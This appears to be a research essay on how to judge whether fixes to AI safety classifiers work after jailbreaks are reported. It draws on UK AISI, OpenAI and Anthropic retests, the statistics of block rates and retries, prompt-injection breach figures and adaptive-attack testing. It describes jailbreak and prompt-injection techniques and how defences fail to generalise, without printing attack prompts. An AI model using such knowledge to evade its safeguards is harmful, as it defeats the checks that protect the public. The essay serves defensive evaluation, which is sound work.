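With grey-box access, the test system shows classifier labels and never bans anyone, so it already differs from the public product, but the parts that decide what to block still need to be the same. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave its private testers a custom connection that mirrored the product's behaviour while showing them extra information. An institute could check such a claim itself by sending the same few hundred requests to both systems and comparing which ones each blocked. It could also finish with a replay on the public product from an ordinary account, although the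 fix would already be live by then.

### New jailbreaks in every round

UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, is the clearest published example of the full cycle. Over several rounds, UK AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and UK AISI tested it again with extensive grey-box access.

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round up to the launch. Testers often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking, so they would have been useful to a capable attacker.

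Every round after the first also retested the previous fixes. The published account does not give the results of replaying the earlier jailbreaks, so OpenAI's fixes may have stopped every one. If they did, a replay alone would have made the safeguards look much stronger than UK AISI's results did. The institute had to search for new attacks to discover that the system was still vulnerable to them.

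OpenAI wrote that, as of launch, it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that UK AISI reported. It did not quite claim that every mitigation succeeded, and its statement covers only the reported jailbreaks. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. To its credit, OpenAI published that expectation in its own system card. It also said that it would continue to work with the institute, including on more tests of the same model.

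Four private testing organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June, with much of the same grey-box access. OpenAI stated more firmly that it had mitigated all of their findings before launch. But it does not report how many universal jailbreaks they found or whether they tested the final mitigations, which makes their results hard to compare with UK AISI's.

These results don't establish that OpenAI's safeguards have weakened since 2025. UK AISI's earlier, more favourable verdict was about biology, while this one was about cybersecurity, where ordinary defensive work looks much more like an attack. The two verdicts also covered different models. A fair comparison would need the same testers, with similar access and time, to attack both sets of safeguards in the same domain.

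OpenAI still released GPT-5.6 and included these findings in its system card. It argued that several other barriers stood between a jailbreak and serious harm, including account monitoring and the difficulty of completing a real attack. An institute's retest can inform that judgement, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

### Retests in the September 2026 system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in early September. Their system cards describe plenty of safeguard testing, but OpenAI itself ran the clearest replays of old attacks.

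Anthropic wrote in the summary of its Claude Fable 5.1 card that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, but less severe ones could still exist. The summary gives no result for the Amazon technique that led to the June fix. Because Fable 5.1 allows some vulnerability discovery, retesting that technique would require a new pass mark that separates the permitted discovery from the exploit writing that Anthropic still restricts.

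OpenAI gave a fuller account of how it tested Astra. It replayed known jailbreaks against the new model and its safeguards and found no material regressions, meaning old attacks had not started working again. Neither cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports nor systematic variations on known attacks produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. OpenAI does not say in this account whether the replayed attacks included those UK AISI had reported in July.

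Then OpenAI searched for new techniques and found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. It added mitigations and was still testing them against new and adapted attacks when it published the card. As in UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6, the old attacks failed but a search found new ones that worked, although this time the developer did both the retesting and the search.

OpenAI also tested Astra's refusal training without the classifiers, on a fixed set of difficult prompts. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because OpenAI had used other AI models to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models. To make the test harder, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training. The test falls between a replay and a search for new attacks, because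 the prompts were new to Astra but were fixed in advance and could not adapt to its answers.

Four private outside organisations attacked Astra's safeguards with grey-box access and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and OpenAI then measured how much of its ability the model kept. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI does not say how many hours or attempts the testing took, or describe the jailbreaks that did not meet the criteria.

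SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the same test on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. With its safeguards in place, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Readers can see both changes because an outside body used one test on the two systems. However, the model and its safeguards changed together, so readers cannot tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from any particular fix.

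The card's section on jailbreak testing lists no safeguard test by UK AISI or CAISI and describes no outside tester rechecking a specific fix. For the new jailbreaks that OpenAI found in Astra, it reports only OpenAI's own retesting.

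## What does blocking 99% of a known attack prove?

A 99% block rate on a known attack means that the reported technique failed in almost all the attempts testers sampled against the configuration they tested. The rate doesn't measure how well the safeguards handle attacks outside that sample. Even for the reported technique, the same percentage can mean very different levels of protection, because attackers can retry and testers can count attempts and successes in several ways.

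This narrow result is still useful. Suppose a technique got past the safeguards in half of all attempts before a fix and in ten of 1,000 afterwards. Chance could not plausibly explain that drop, so the fix works against this technique. The developer can also keep the 1,000 attempts and rerun them whenever it retrains the classifier, changes a threshold or updates the model, since any of these could accidentally undo the fix. If 30 attempts succeeded in a later run, the fix would probably have weakened, but a rise from ten to 14 could easily be chance.

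A rerun is necessary because results from one configuration are a poor guide to results in another. VentureBeat reported an extreme case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The attack was a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. In a constrained coding environment, it failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, the breach rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1% with safeguards on.

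### How many attempts?

In a hypothetical test, ten of 1,000 independent attempts get through. The observed bypass rate is 1%, but the true rate, meaning the rate over an unlimited number of similar attempts, could be higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the true rate were at the top of that range, only about 2.5% of such tests would produce ten or fewer bypasses. The same share would produce ten or more if the true rate were at the bottom.

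So this test does not establish that the safeguards block over 99% of attempts. To support that claim with 95% confidence, a test of 1,000 attempts could have at most four bypasses. Without knowing the number of trials, outsiders can't calculate such a range for the "over 99%" figure that Anthropic gave for the Amazon technique.

The usual textbook shortcut for a 95% confidence interval works poorly for rare events. It takes the observed rate *p* and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of attempts. For ten bypasses in 1,000 attempts, it gives 0.4% to 1.6%, which is slightly too low at both ends. For no bypasses, it gives a range of zero width however few attempts were made, which wrongly treats the safeguards as proven perfect. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a UK AISI paper on automated grading, warns that intervals of this type often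 understate uncertainty when data are limited.

A test with no bypasses needs a different calculation. If each attempt gets through with probability *p*, the safeguards stop *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want to rule out any *p* that would make a clean run less than, say, 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the borderline value is about 3/*n*.

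If a classifier blocks every one of n attempts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on its true bypass rate, at 95% confidence. After 100 attempts with no bypass, the true rate could still be about 3%. Supporting a block rate above 99% takes about 300 attempts with no bypass, or 299 by the exact formula. If one attempt gets through, the total required rises to 473.

These numbers are valid only if the testers fixed the number of attempts in advance. A developer could instead restart the count whenever a bypass appears and report only the first run of 299 attempts with no bypass. If the true bypass rate is exactly 1%, each run has about a 5% chance of producing that result, so over ten runs the developer has about a 40% chance of getting one to report.

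Testers often want to stop early because long tasks are expensive to run, and they can do so without cheating if they follow a stated rule. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free tool from UK AISI that monitors test results as they come in. It stops the test once the credible interval (roughly, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) is narrower than a width the tester has chosen, or once additional data no longer narrows it. Across nine trial settings on public benchmarks, optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs, while changing the scores by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale.

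An error of 0.6 percentage points hardly matters for a model that gets half its answers right, but it is more than half of a 1% bypass rate. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges this problem, noting that a single rare success can be the whole point of a test. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of five percentage points is in effect a target of one.

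Pilditch tested that safeguard separately, but it played no part in the nine main trials, where even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. By default, it also has no effect when the estimated bypass rate is, say, 1.5%. Someone checking a claim of 99% would need to choose a much narrower target than the five points used in the trials. Pilditch also requires testers to make their attempts in random order, because if they replay the closest copies of an attack first and the looser variations last, stopping early will leave out the variations.

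### What happens when an attacker retries?

If each attempt independently gets through with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At a bypass rate of 1%, that chance is about 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100. If the bypass rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, as in the invented test, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be anywhere from about 39% to 84%.

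Real attempts are rarely independent. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI tried five prompt-injection tasks 25 times each against an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for newer models. The table compares these results with what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt.

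| System attacked | Source | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 57% | 80% after 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schneier on Security | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | Nearly 100% |

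These attacks are prompt injections rather than jailbreaks of a retrained classifier, so the percentages do not apply to Fable 5. Still, retries helped the attacker in every case, but by less than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.5, the prediction is fairly close after ten attempts and far too high after 100.

The most likely reason is that some requests are much easier to get through than others. Two systems, each facing 100 different prompts, could both have an average bypass rate of 1%. In the first, every prompt has a 1% chance on each attempt, so after 100 attempts at each, about 63 of them will have got through at least once. In the second, one prompt always gets through and the other 99 never do, so retrying doesn't get any more prompts through. A test that tries each prompt once could easily give the same result for both systems.

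The second system isn't necessarily safer. Whoever finds the one prompt that gets through will succeed with it every time and can share it. An attacker who needs one particular answer will probably fail, but one who would accept any software flaw can keep changing the request. If each attempt uses a randomly chosen prompt, the original formula applies, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is again 63%.

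Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed how much this unevenness matters in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They sent 100 harmful prompts to two versions of Llama 2, an older open model, and sampled 49 answers to each prompt under each of 49 settings. As they raised the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, the single-attempt success rate stayed around 20% until the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose, because many prompts that had almost no chance of success at lower temperatures now had a small one.

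A related test on the smaller Llama 2 model used no jailbreak. It requested 50 answers to each of 160 supposedly harmful prompts at a high temperature, and for 83% of the prompts at least one answer counted as a success. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different grader. Llama 2 was not protected by a modern classifier, but the result suggests that some apparently clever attacks owe much of their success to repetition.

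Account bans limit how many times an attacker can retry. If a developer bans an account after 20 blocked attempts and the bypass rate is 1%, an attacker has about an 18% chance of getting through before losing the account. Using five accounts brings the total back to 100 attempts and raises the chance to 63%, unless the developer links the accounts. The developer also can't ban people too readily, because false positives would then get many honest programmers banned.

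Many bypasses also give the attacker nothing useful. If only one in five produces a useful answer, a 1% bypass rate means that 0.2% of attempts produce one, and the chance of getting at least one in 100 independent attempts falls to about 18%. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreak severity accounts for retries in its "ease of weaponization" score, which is low for a technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries and high for one that works on the first or second try.

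### Ten prompts, a hundred runs each

Repeating the same few prompts makes a test look larger than it is. Suppose testers write ten versions of a reported attack and run each 100 times. They can truthfully report 1,000 attempts, but a classifier that catches a prompt once will probably catch it again, so the hundredth run adds much less information than a new prompt would.

The intra-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are when the same prompt is run repeatedly. When ρ is 0, a repeat is as informative as a new prompt, and when ρ is 1, every run of a prompt gives the same result, so repeats add no information. To find how many independent attempts a test is equivalent to, divide the total number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per prompt. If 10 prompts are run 100 times each and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 =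 20.8, so the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 48 independent attempts.

By the rule of three, a clean result from 48 independent attempts shows with 95% confidence only that the block rate is at least about 94%. Repeating the same ten prompts more times would barely help, because with this correlation they can never count as more than 50 independent attempts. Running 100 prompts ten times each would take the same number of attempts but count as about 357 independent ones. The testers also can't estimate ρ from a clean run, since every prompt gave the same result. They would have to estimate it from another test or use enough different prompts that its value hardly matters.

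The same problem could affect a published figure such as Fable 5's ExploitBench result, in which 407 of 410 episodes were flagged. If the episodes were independent, the 95% interval for the true flag rate would be roughly 97.9% to 99.8%. But the test ran ten episodes on each of only 41 software flaws. If results for the same flaw had a correlation of 0.2, which is purely an assumption, the 410 episodes would give about as much information as 146 independent ones, and the interval would be considerably wider.

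Whether each repeated run of a prompt counts as a full observation depends on what the test is meant to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a February 2026 report, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. A thousand runs of the same ten prompts can show precisely how often the safeguards stop those prompts. But a claim about the attack technique covers the wider population of similar prompts, because attackers will not limit themselves to the testers' wording.

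NIST recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation between repeats of the same question. The AI models it tested averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but on one task the results varied more between questions and less between repeats. Extra repeats would therefore have been less useful on that task, which the averages alone don't show.

### Grading mistakes

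A log can show whether the classifier was triggered, but not whether the attack succeeded. A block may come too late, and an unblocked answer may be a refusal or nonsense. Judging success requires reading the answers, and in large tests another AI model, called an autograder, usually does this.

Suppose a grader recognises a share *TPR* (the true positive rate) of real bypasses and wrongly reports a share *FPR* (the false positive rate) of failed attempts as bypasses. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if the true bypass rate is α, the expected reported rate is *TPR* × α + *FPR* × (1 − α). For example, a hypothetical grader might catch 90% of real bypasses and wrongly flag 1% of failed attempts. If the true bypass rate is 1%, the expected reported rate is about 1.9%, and more than half of the reported bypasses will be mistakes.

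A grader that misses bypasses makes the fix look better than it is. If the true bypass rate is 1.5% and the grader misses half of the bypasses, the reported block rate is 99.25% instead of 98.5%. The grader's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because even a grader that labelled every attempt as blocked would be right 98.5% of the time while reporting a 100% block rate.

Grading errors can also distort a comparison between old and new safeguards. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. But the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. A fix could easily create such a difference, for instance if the grader mistakes harmless answers from the fallback model for bypasses.

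Researchers have found several systematic faults in autograders. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* mentions a preference for long answers and for answers from the grader's own model family, and recommends checking a grader on the specific task it will be used for. The paper on *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool from the research organisation RAND (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), adds that verdicts can depend on the wording of the grading instructions. It also cites studies in which a simple grader with a written scoring guide did as well as or better than more complicated ones.

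Running more attempts reduces random error but doesn't remove consistent bias. To tell the two apart, Dubois and colleagues propose that a human and an autograder score the same answers. The tester then fits a statistical model with separate terms for who graded the answer, which system wrote it and how long it is. An extra term can show whether the grader is more lenient towards one system than another, which matters when comparing old and new safeguards. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data, so it doesn't give error rates for graders of cyber or biology answers.

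Checking a grader by hand takes more work when bypasses are rare. If a grader labels 990 of 1,000 attempts as blocked, and an expert checks 100 of those 990 and agrees with every label, the rule of three implies that the grader could still be wrong about 3% of the 990. That is about 30 missed bypasses, three times as many as the ten it found.

### Prompts, conversations or completed tasks

Testers can calculate several block rates from the same log. Suppose they hold 100 conversations of ten prompts each. Ten prompts get through, each in a different conversation, and two of those conversations end with a working exploit. The safeguards blocked 99% of prompts, kept 90% of conversations free of any bypass, and prevented a working exploit in 98% of conversations. If one answer is enough to help an attacker, a developer that reported only the first figure would make the safeguards look better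 than they are. The third figure is the most relevant if an attacker needs the whole exploit.

Testers can also raise the block rate by including attempts that were never likely to succeed. If 500 of 1,000 attempts would have failed against the old safeguards too, blocking them is no evidence that the fix works. If ten of the other 500 get through, the new safeguards have stopped 98% of the attempts that used to work, but the overall block rate is still 99%.

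Some test sets also include harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to represent prohibited political activity. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Letting harmless requests through is not a failure of the safeguards, and blocking them prevents no harm.

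Published "attack success rates" usually count goals rather than attempts. A goal is something the attacker wants, such as instructions for a phishing site, and researchers allow different numbers of tries per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its own method could succeed with any of 392 answers to each prompt, while the rival had only one.

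The same mismatch could make a useless fix look effective. Suppose each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting through, both before and after retraining. If the developer made 50 attempts at each goal against the old safeguards and one against the new ones, the success rate per goal would appear to fall from about 64% to 2%.

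## Why can a fix stop the known attack and miss the next one?

Retraining may cover little beyond the reported attack, and someone who wants to misuse the model can use any other attack that works. Even a flawless test of the known attack, with thousands of independent attempts and accurate grading, measures only how often that attack succeeds.

### The best attack within reach

The argument has four steps:

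1. A known-attack test estimates the success rate of one attack. Call the attack *a* and its success rate *p*(*a*).
2. An attacker with a budget *c*, in hours or money, can use any attack that costs *c* or less to find and run.
3. The attacker uses whichever of these works best. The rate that matters is therefore *M*(*c*), the highest *p*(*a*) among all attacks that cost *c* or less.
4. A fix that stops only one attack lowers *M*(*c*) only if that attack was the best available, and then only as far as the next best.

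In the invented example below, a developer receives a report of attack A and retrains its classifier.

| Attack | Hours needed | Success before the fix | Success after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reported) | 2 | 80% | 1% |
| B | 3 | 76% | 74% |
| C | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| D | 60 | 90% | 90% |

A test of the known attack would show its success rate falling from 80% to 1%, but that result is accurate only for an attacker who gives up after two hours. An attacker with three hours would switch to attack B, so their best success rate would fall only from 80% to 74%. An attacker with 60 hours would already have chosen attack D, so the fix would change nothing for them.

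The third step is the easiest to dispute. Real attackers don't know the success rate of every attack, and many copy whatever is circulating online. Replaying the published attack is close to the right test for those people. The maximum success rate is a better guide to what a skilled and patient group could do, and to what everyone else could do once that group shared its work.

A high average success rate can hide a weakness to one type of attack. *Safety Instincts* (2025) presented a method for training models to refuse harmful requests and tested it on 20 types of jailbreak. On one small model, the method stopped 99.6% of attacks on average. It stopped more than 99% for 19 of the types, but only a little over 90% for the other. An attacker who knew to use that type would succeed far more often than the 0.4% average suggests.

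When OpenAI tests GPT-5.6's refusal training without the classifiers, it reports a measure closer to the maximum, the model's worst-case success at resisting attacks for a given attacker budget. OpenAI warns that this score becomes noisier as the budget grows, because both the model and the grader have to handle every attack correctly. A single grading error can completely change a worst-case score, though it hardly changes an average.

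### What "for this attack" means

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically. The search used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak it found on the CyberGym benchmark, where tasks can involve using software tools hundreds of times.

With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards running, the jailbroken model initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI added mitigations, the rate fell to 0% "for this attack".

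Those three words accurately limit the claim. OpenAI measured the success rate of one attack before and after a fix and found a real improvement. It doesn't report how well the second-best jailbreak worked after the mitigations, which would give a lower bound on the highest success rate any jailbreak could achieve against the improved system. It also doesn't give results from a new search for jailbreaks against that system, although it promised to keep searching after launch.

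Meanwhile, UK AISI's testers were still finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, often within hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's 0% because the testers were looking for any jailbreak that worked. UK AISI had grey-box access, and OpenAI doesn't say which mitigations were in place in each round, so the two efforts may have faced different versions of the safeguards. Even so, 80 chip-years of automated searching did not make expert testing unnecessary.

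### Surface features and harmful purpose

Suppose the museum's staff collect 200 messages that got quiz answers out of the chatbot, and all 200 happen to begin with "Good morning". When the staff retrain the filter on these messages, it could learn to block either requests for quiz answers or messages that begin with "Good morning". In both cases, it would stop all 200 messages in a replay.

Two further tests would tell these filters apart. The staff could request quiz answers without the greeting. A filter that had learned only the greeting would let that request through. They could also send "Good morning, when does the café open?", which the same filter would block. A good retest therefore needs new harmful requests that lack the accidental features of the reported ones, and harmless requests that have those features.

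Real classifiers do learn such accidents. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts using 18 public datasets. The main score was AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. On one model, the AUC fell from 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts to 0.912 when Fomin held out a whole dataset at a time. This means the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

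The drop on the held-out prompts ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models, and several standard remedies failed to eliminate it. The likely explanation is that each dataset has its own style. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was often enough to get the right answer. Nobody had designed the held-out prompts to beat these probes, so a determined attacker could probably cause a larger drop.

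The examples in a jailbreak report usually come from one team using one technique over a few days. If a developer retrains on those examples alone, the classifier can easily learn the team's style.

### How far do fixes generalise?

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly on models that are now old. The researchers gave each defence as few as one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, and the researchers used these to update the defence.

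Retraining a classifier on the enlarged set worked best. With one example per strategy, new attacks using the same strategies succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Variants of each strategy that the classifier had not been trained on succeeded less than 1/15 as often as before. If both kinds of attack had started with the same success rate and fallen by exactly those factors, the unfamiliar variants would now succeed 16 times as often as the familiar attacks, and replaying the known attacks would not reveal that difference.

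A simpler fix that filtered prompts by matching patterns in the text did nearly as well as the retrained classifier on familiar attacks, but lost much more of its advantage on the variants, as one would expect from a method that can only use surface features. Adding generated examples to the reported ones cut the retrained classifier's attack success rate from 12% to about 1.3% across familiar and unseen attacks together, probably because varied examples have fewer accidental features in common. A developer that says it "retrained on the reported attack" could mean training with or without the generated examples.

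These results are encouraging. The researchers adjusted the threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same, so the improvement did not come from blocking more of everything. But every "unseen" attack was a variant of a strategy the defence had already been exposed to. The experiment doesn't show what happens when an attacker invents a seventh strategy.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about that case. It describes a defence built into the model itself and normally trained on three families of harmful prompts, two of them jailbreaks. That version rejected 96.58% of attacks on average, and a version trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.44%. The second version could not have memorised what jailbreaks look like, so it must have learned something more general. However, both figures are averages, and one family of attacks could still succeed much more often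 than the rest.

Training on a broad definition of harm, as Sharma and colleagues do with their constitution, may help for the same reason. The classifier is then trained on generated examples from across the prohibited category, including many that nobody has reported. This helps only if the definition covers the harm and the examples resemble what attackers will write.

### Old jailbreaks and newly written ones

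Leaving an attack out of the training data doesn't necessarily make it a hard test. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested classifiers that Google DeepMind was considering for detecting cyberattack requests. They made two harder test sets from plain harmful requests, one by applying jailbreaks that were already public and the other by having an AI model write new versions. They used neither set to train the probes or choose their thresholds.

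The table compares three of the classifiers: the probe that the researchers selected for further work, an ordinary language model instructed to act as a classifier, and a more sensitive probe.

| Classifier | Plain requests missed | Public jailbreaks missed | Newly written attacks missed | Very long harmless coding prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 1.23% |
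| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.7% |
| More sensitive probe | 8.35% | 0.8% | 3.94% | 43.97% |

The selected probe looks more than three times as good as Gemini 2.5 Flash on public jailbreaks, but it misses about twice as many newly written attacks. Someone choosing between them based on the public jailbreaks would have picked the one that was worse against new attacks, although cost and false positives also matter in practice.

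The selected probe also missed fewer requests with a public jailbreak added than the same requests in plain form. The jailbreaks may have made the requests easier to recognise. If so, the probe's excellent score on old jailbreaks partly reflects how familiar those jailbreaks are.

The more sensitive probe caught nearly all the new attacks, but it also flagged 44% of the very long harmless prompts, so it would be useless in a product for programmers. A developer can always make a fix generalise better by blocking more, so a test of generalisation means little without the false positive rate.

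Kramár and colleagues call the newly written set "adaptive red teaming", but the attacking model wrote each attack in one go, without learning from the classifier's response. They had tried a more elaborate version with feedback and found it was not significantly better. Even so, they say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Choosing the attacks after the fix

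In an adaptive test, skilled people choose their attacks after learning about the fix. This order matters more than the number of attacks, because a developer can tune a defence to any fixed collection, perhaps without meaning to, and a high score is then weak evidence that the defence will stop other attacks. In an adaptive test, the developer doesn't know in advance which attacks the defence has to stop.

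Other defences have a poor record under this kind of test. Fomin cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Peng and colleagues describe a similar history in computer vision, where researchers often defeated new defences by tuning existing attacks. They also warn that attackers who know how a rapid-response system works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

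Adaptive tests still can't measure the maximum success rate. If testers spend 20 hours and find an attack that succeeds 30% of the time, the maximum for people with their skill, access and time is at least 30%. If they find nothing, the maximum could be low, or they could have overlooked something. The rule of three, which estimates an upper limit on the success rate after a run of failed attempts, doesn't help here. It assumes that future attempts resemble the tested ones, and testers can't randomly sample attacks that haven't been invented yet.

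A failed search for new attacks is only as convincing as the search was thorough. Twenty hours of testing by people who have beaten similar systems is much better evidence than the same amount by beginners. The result is also more convincing if the same testers, using the same methods, could still break the old version.

The evidence also goes out of date. Once the developer trains on a new attack that testers reported, it becomes a known attack, and blocking it is weaker evidence that the fix generalises. Testers have to search for new attacks again to learn whether the latest fix does.

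### Incomplete software patches

Software engineers have a similar problem with incomplete patches. Suppose a shop's website lets any customer open other people's receipts by changing a number in the page's address. An engineer adds a check to that page, which stops the reported trick. But the shop's mobile app fetches receipts by a different route that has no check. Someone who reads about the patch and tries the app will find the same flaw.

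In both cases, the developer has repaired the reported example without removing its cause, and rerunning that example can't reveal the mistake. The remedy is also similar up to a point. The engineer should ask why the flaw existed, look for other places the same reasoning applies, and invite someone else to try variants.

The engineer can complete the fix in a way that a classifier's developer can't, by moving the check to the database that holds the receipts, so that every route has to pass through it. The rule is exact, because a receipt either belongs to the customer or doesn't, and the engineer can list the routes and test each one. A safety classifier already checks every request, but it has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones across an endless variety of wordings, and no line of code contains the error. Retraining can also change its scores on unrelated requests, whereas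 a small patch usually leaves the rest of a program unchanged.

Fixing a classifier has some advantages over patching software. Customers may take months to install a software patch, but a developer that runs its own model can change the classifier for everyone at once. Attackers can often learn what was wrong with a program by comparing it before and after a patch, but they can't do this with a classifier on the developer's servers. They can still send it requests and see what it blocks.

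### Does a fix have to be perfect?

A fix can be worthwhile without stopping every attack. People lock their doors even though locksmiths can open them, because most burglars are not locksmiths. Similarly, a fix that barely reduces the most that experts can achieve may stop nearly everyone else.

Suppose 100 people want to misuse the model in the invented example, and 70 of them will give up after two hours. Attack A works for about 56 of those 70 before the fix and about one afterwards. The maximum-over-attacks argument shows that the fix is incomplete, since the 30 more patient attackers can switch to B or D, but the fix still prevents a lot of misuse.

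But the 70 don't have to find B themselves. If one of the other 30 posts it online, everyone can use it within minutes. The fix therefore helps only until the next attack becomes public, and then not again until the developer blocks that one too. How quickly the developer notices and responds matters as much as how strong each fix is.

In a simple model, attackers need ten days on average to find a new universal jailbreak, the developer takes two days to notice and fix it, and the search then starts again. The system is vulnerable for two days in every twelve, or about 17% of the time. If a stronger classifier makes the search take 30 days, this falls to about 6%. If the classifier stays the same but the developer notices and fixes each jailbreak in six hours, it falls to about 2%. Real attackers may keep a jailbreak secret, in which case the developer may never notice or fix it.

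Peng and colleagues argue that rapid fixes are most suitable when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker has to work with the model over a long period. The developer may then have time to intervene before the damage becomes serious. If a single answer could cause great harm, a fix two days later is too late. Rapid fixes are therefore probably more useful against attempts to break into a well-defended network, which usually take many steps, than against requests where one detailed answer is all the attacker needs.

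### Hours to the first universal jailbreak

If a fix is meant to increase the effort an attack takes, testers should try to measure that effort. One common measure is how long experts take to find the first universal jailbreak. In the notation above, this is roughly the smallest budget *c* at which *M*(*c*) reaches the level testers count as success. Unlike a block rate, it goes up only if the developer has dealt with all the easier attacks that the testers can find.

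The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the safeguards against biological misuse on two systems released six months apart. The institute took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older system and over seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long. The jailbreaks had similar success rates, 98% on the older system and 89% on the newer one. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

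The testers used an already public vulnerability on the first system but had to invent an attack on the second. The ten minutes spent on the first system therefore excludes the time someone else took to discover the vulnerability, and the 40-fold increase partly reflects the difference between copying an attack and inventing one. Fixing known attacks helps because attackers who can no longer copy one have to do the harder work of inventing their own. But if someone published the seven-hour attack before the developer fixed it, the time needed could fall back to minutes.

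The increase comes from one pair of systems and doesn't apply to AI systems in general. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes it as happening "between model generations", which makes it sound like a trend. But the institute's own report says that progress has been much more limited for some systems and for misuse outside biology.

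*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of UK AISI's testing team, reports that the team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A developer could truthfully quote the five-hour figure while most kinds of harmful request remained easy to unlock.

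The time taken is, as Davies puts it, "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the testers' skill, access and luck, and a first success is only one observation. It can also mix human work with computer time, so a tester who leaves an automated search running overnight may record one hour of work or ten.

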